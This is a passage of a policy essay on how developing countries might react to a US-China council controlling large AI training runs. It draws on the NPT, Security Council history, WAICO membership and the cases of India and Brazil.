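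China's nuclear privilege has done it very little harm. Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Vietnam have all ratified the nuclear weapons ban and signed up to WAICO. A government can evidently resent that privilege and still want Chinese training and computing power.

China has also tried to make its nuclear privilege easier for other states to accept. It promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none, and it has ratified the protocols that protect the nuclear-free zones in Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia. The United States has ratified only those for Latin America. China could make a similar promise about a frontier seat, for example never to veto a civilian project in a developing country, but other governments would want to know who decided which projects counted as civilian.

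The UN Security Council is the longest-running test of whether other states accept the standing China asks for. In October 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic by 76 votes to 35, with 26 of the votes in favour coming from African countries. Beijing has had a permanent seat and a veto ever since, and few of the countries that voted for it have turned against it because of those powers. Since 2005 the African Union has asked for at least two permanent seats of its own with the same powers. China says it supports more African representation, but it has not agreed to any text that would provide those seats.

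### Many sponsors, fewer members

China has broad support among developing countries on AI, but fewer governments join when they have to commit themselves. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. By November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members. At most 34 of them are developing countries, excluding China, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, or about a quarter of the Group of 77.

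Co-sponsoring a resolution requires little of a government, and many governments do it for both the United States and China. More than 120 countries had backed an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, about three months before the Chinese one. WAICO may have few signatories because it opened for signature only in July and some governments take years to join an international body. Still, if most developing countries saw China as their natural leader on AI, more of them might have signed by now.

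India's absence matters most, because it has more people than any other country and wants to speak for the Global South itself. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It also disputes its border with China, where 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash in 2020. Despite this rivalry, India was a founding member of the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has the second-largest share of the votes and is the biggest borrower. India may want similar influence before it joins an AI body based in Shanghai.

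The General Assembly committee vote of 25 November 2026 on Russia's AI resolution is further evidence that China cannot count on developing countries to defend its claims. The resolution called for wider access, which should have suited most of them, but 79 of the UN's 193 members voted for it, 57 voted against, and 57 abstained or did not vote. Russia's sponsorship probably put off some of those that abstained or did not vote, but many developing countries evidently prefer not to choose between Washington and its rivals.

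### What a council of two would cost China

A two-power council would be embarrassing for Beijing, given the calls for equal rights in AI in Chinese texts. The history of the NPT suggests that China would not lose many supporters over that embarrassment alone. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty largely between themselves, and in June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The four states that voted against it, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia, all later joined.

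The superpowers had to make concessions to win that majority. Their identical drafts of August 1967 contained no article on disarmament, and other governments insisted on one. Those governments also strengthened the article on peaceful nuclear energy and secured a conference after 25 years to decide the treaty's future. In an AI treaty, developing countries would probably ask for chips, cheap access to models and some way to review the two powers' decisions. China could present itself as their advocate inside the council, and Washington might accept that if the United States did not have to supply most of the chips.

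A ban on large training runs would affect more countries than the ban on nuclear weapons did. Few governments in 1968 had any prospect of building a bomb, so most gave up something they would never have had. The MIRI draft would require American and Chinese approval for training runs starting at 10^22 FLOP, which universities in India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria could reach with a modest grant. Researchers there would need China's approval even to train models that were out of date years ago.

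How much support China would lose therefore depends on the country. Laos or Zambia would lose little from the limits and could still get Chinese training and equipment. India would object loudly, as it did to the NPT, which one of its ministers called nuclear apartheid, but it is already outside WAICO, so China has less support there to lose. The harder cases are countries with real technical ambitions that have so far sided with China on AI, and Brazil is the best example.

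Brazil criticised the NPT as discriminatory for three decades before joining in 1998. It nevertheless built close ties with China after the two countries opened diplomatic relations in 1974, and it is now a founder of WAICO. But it still refuses the stricter inspections of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. If Brazil treated an AI council the same way, it would keep working with China but give the council's inspectors as little access as it could.
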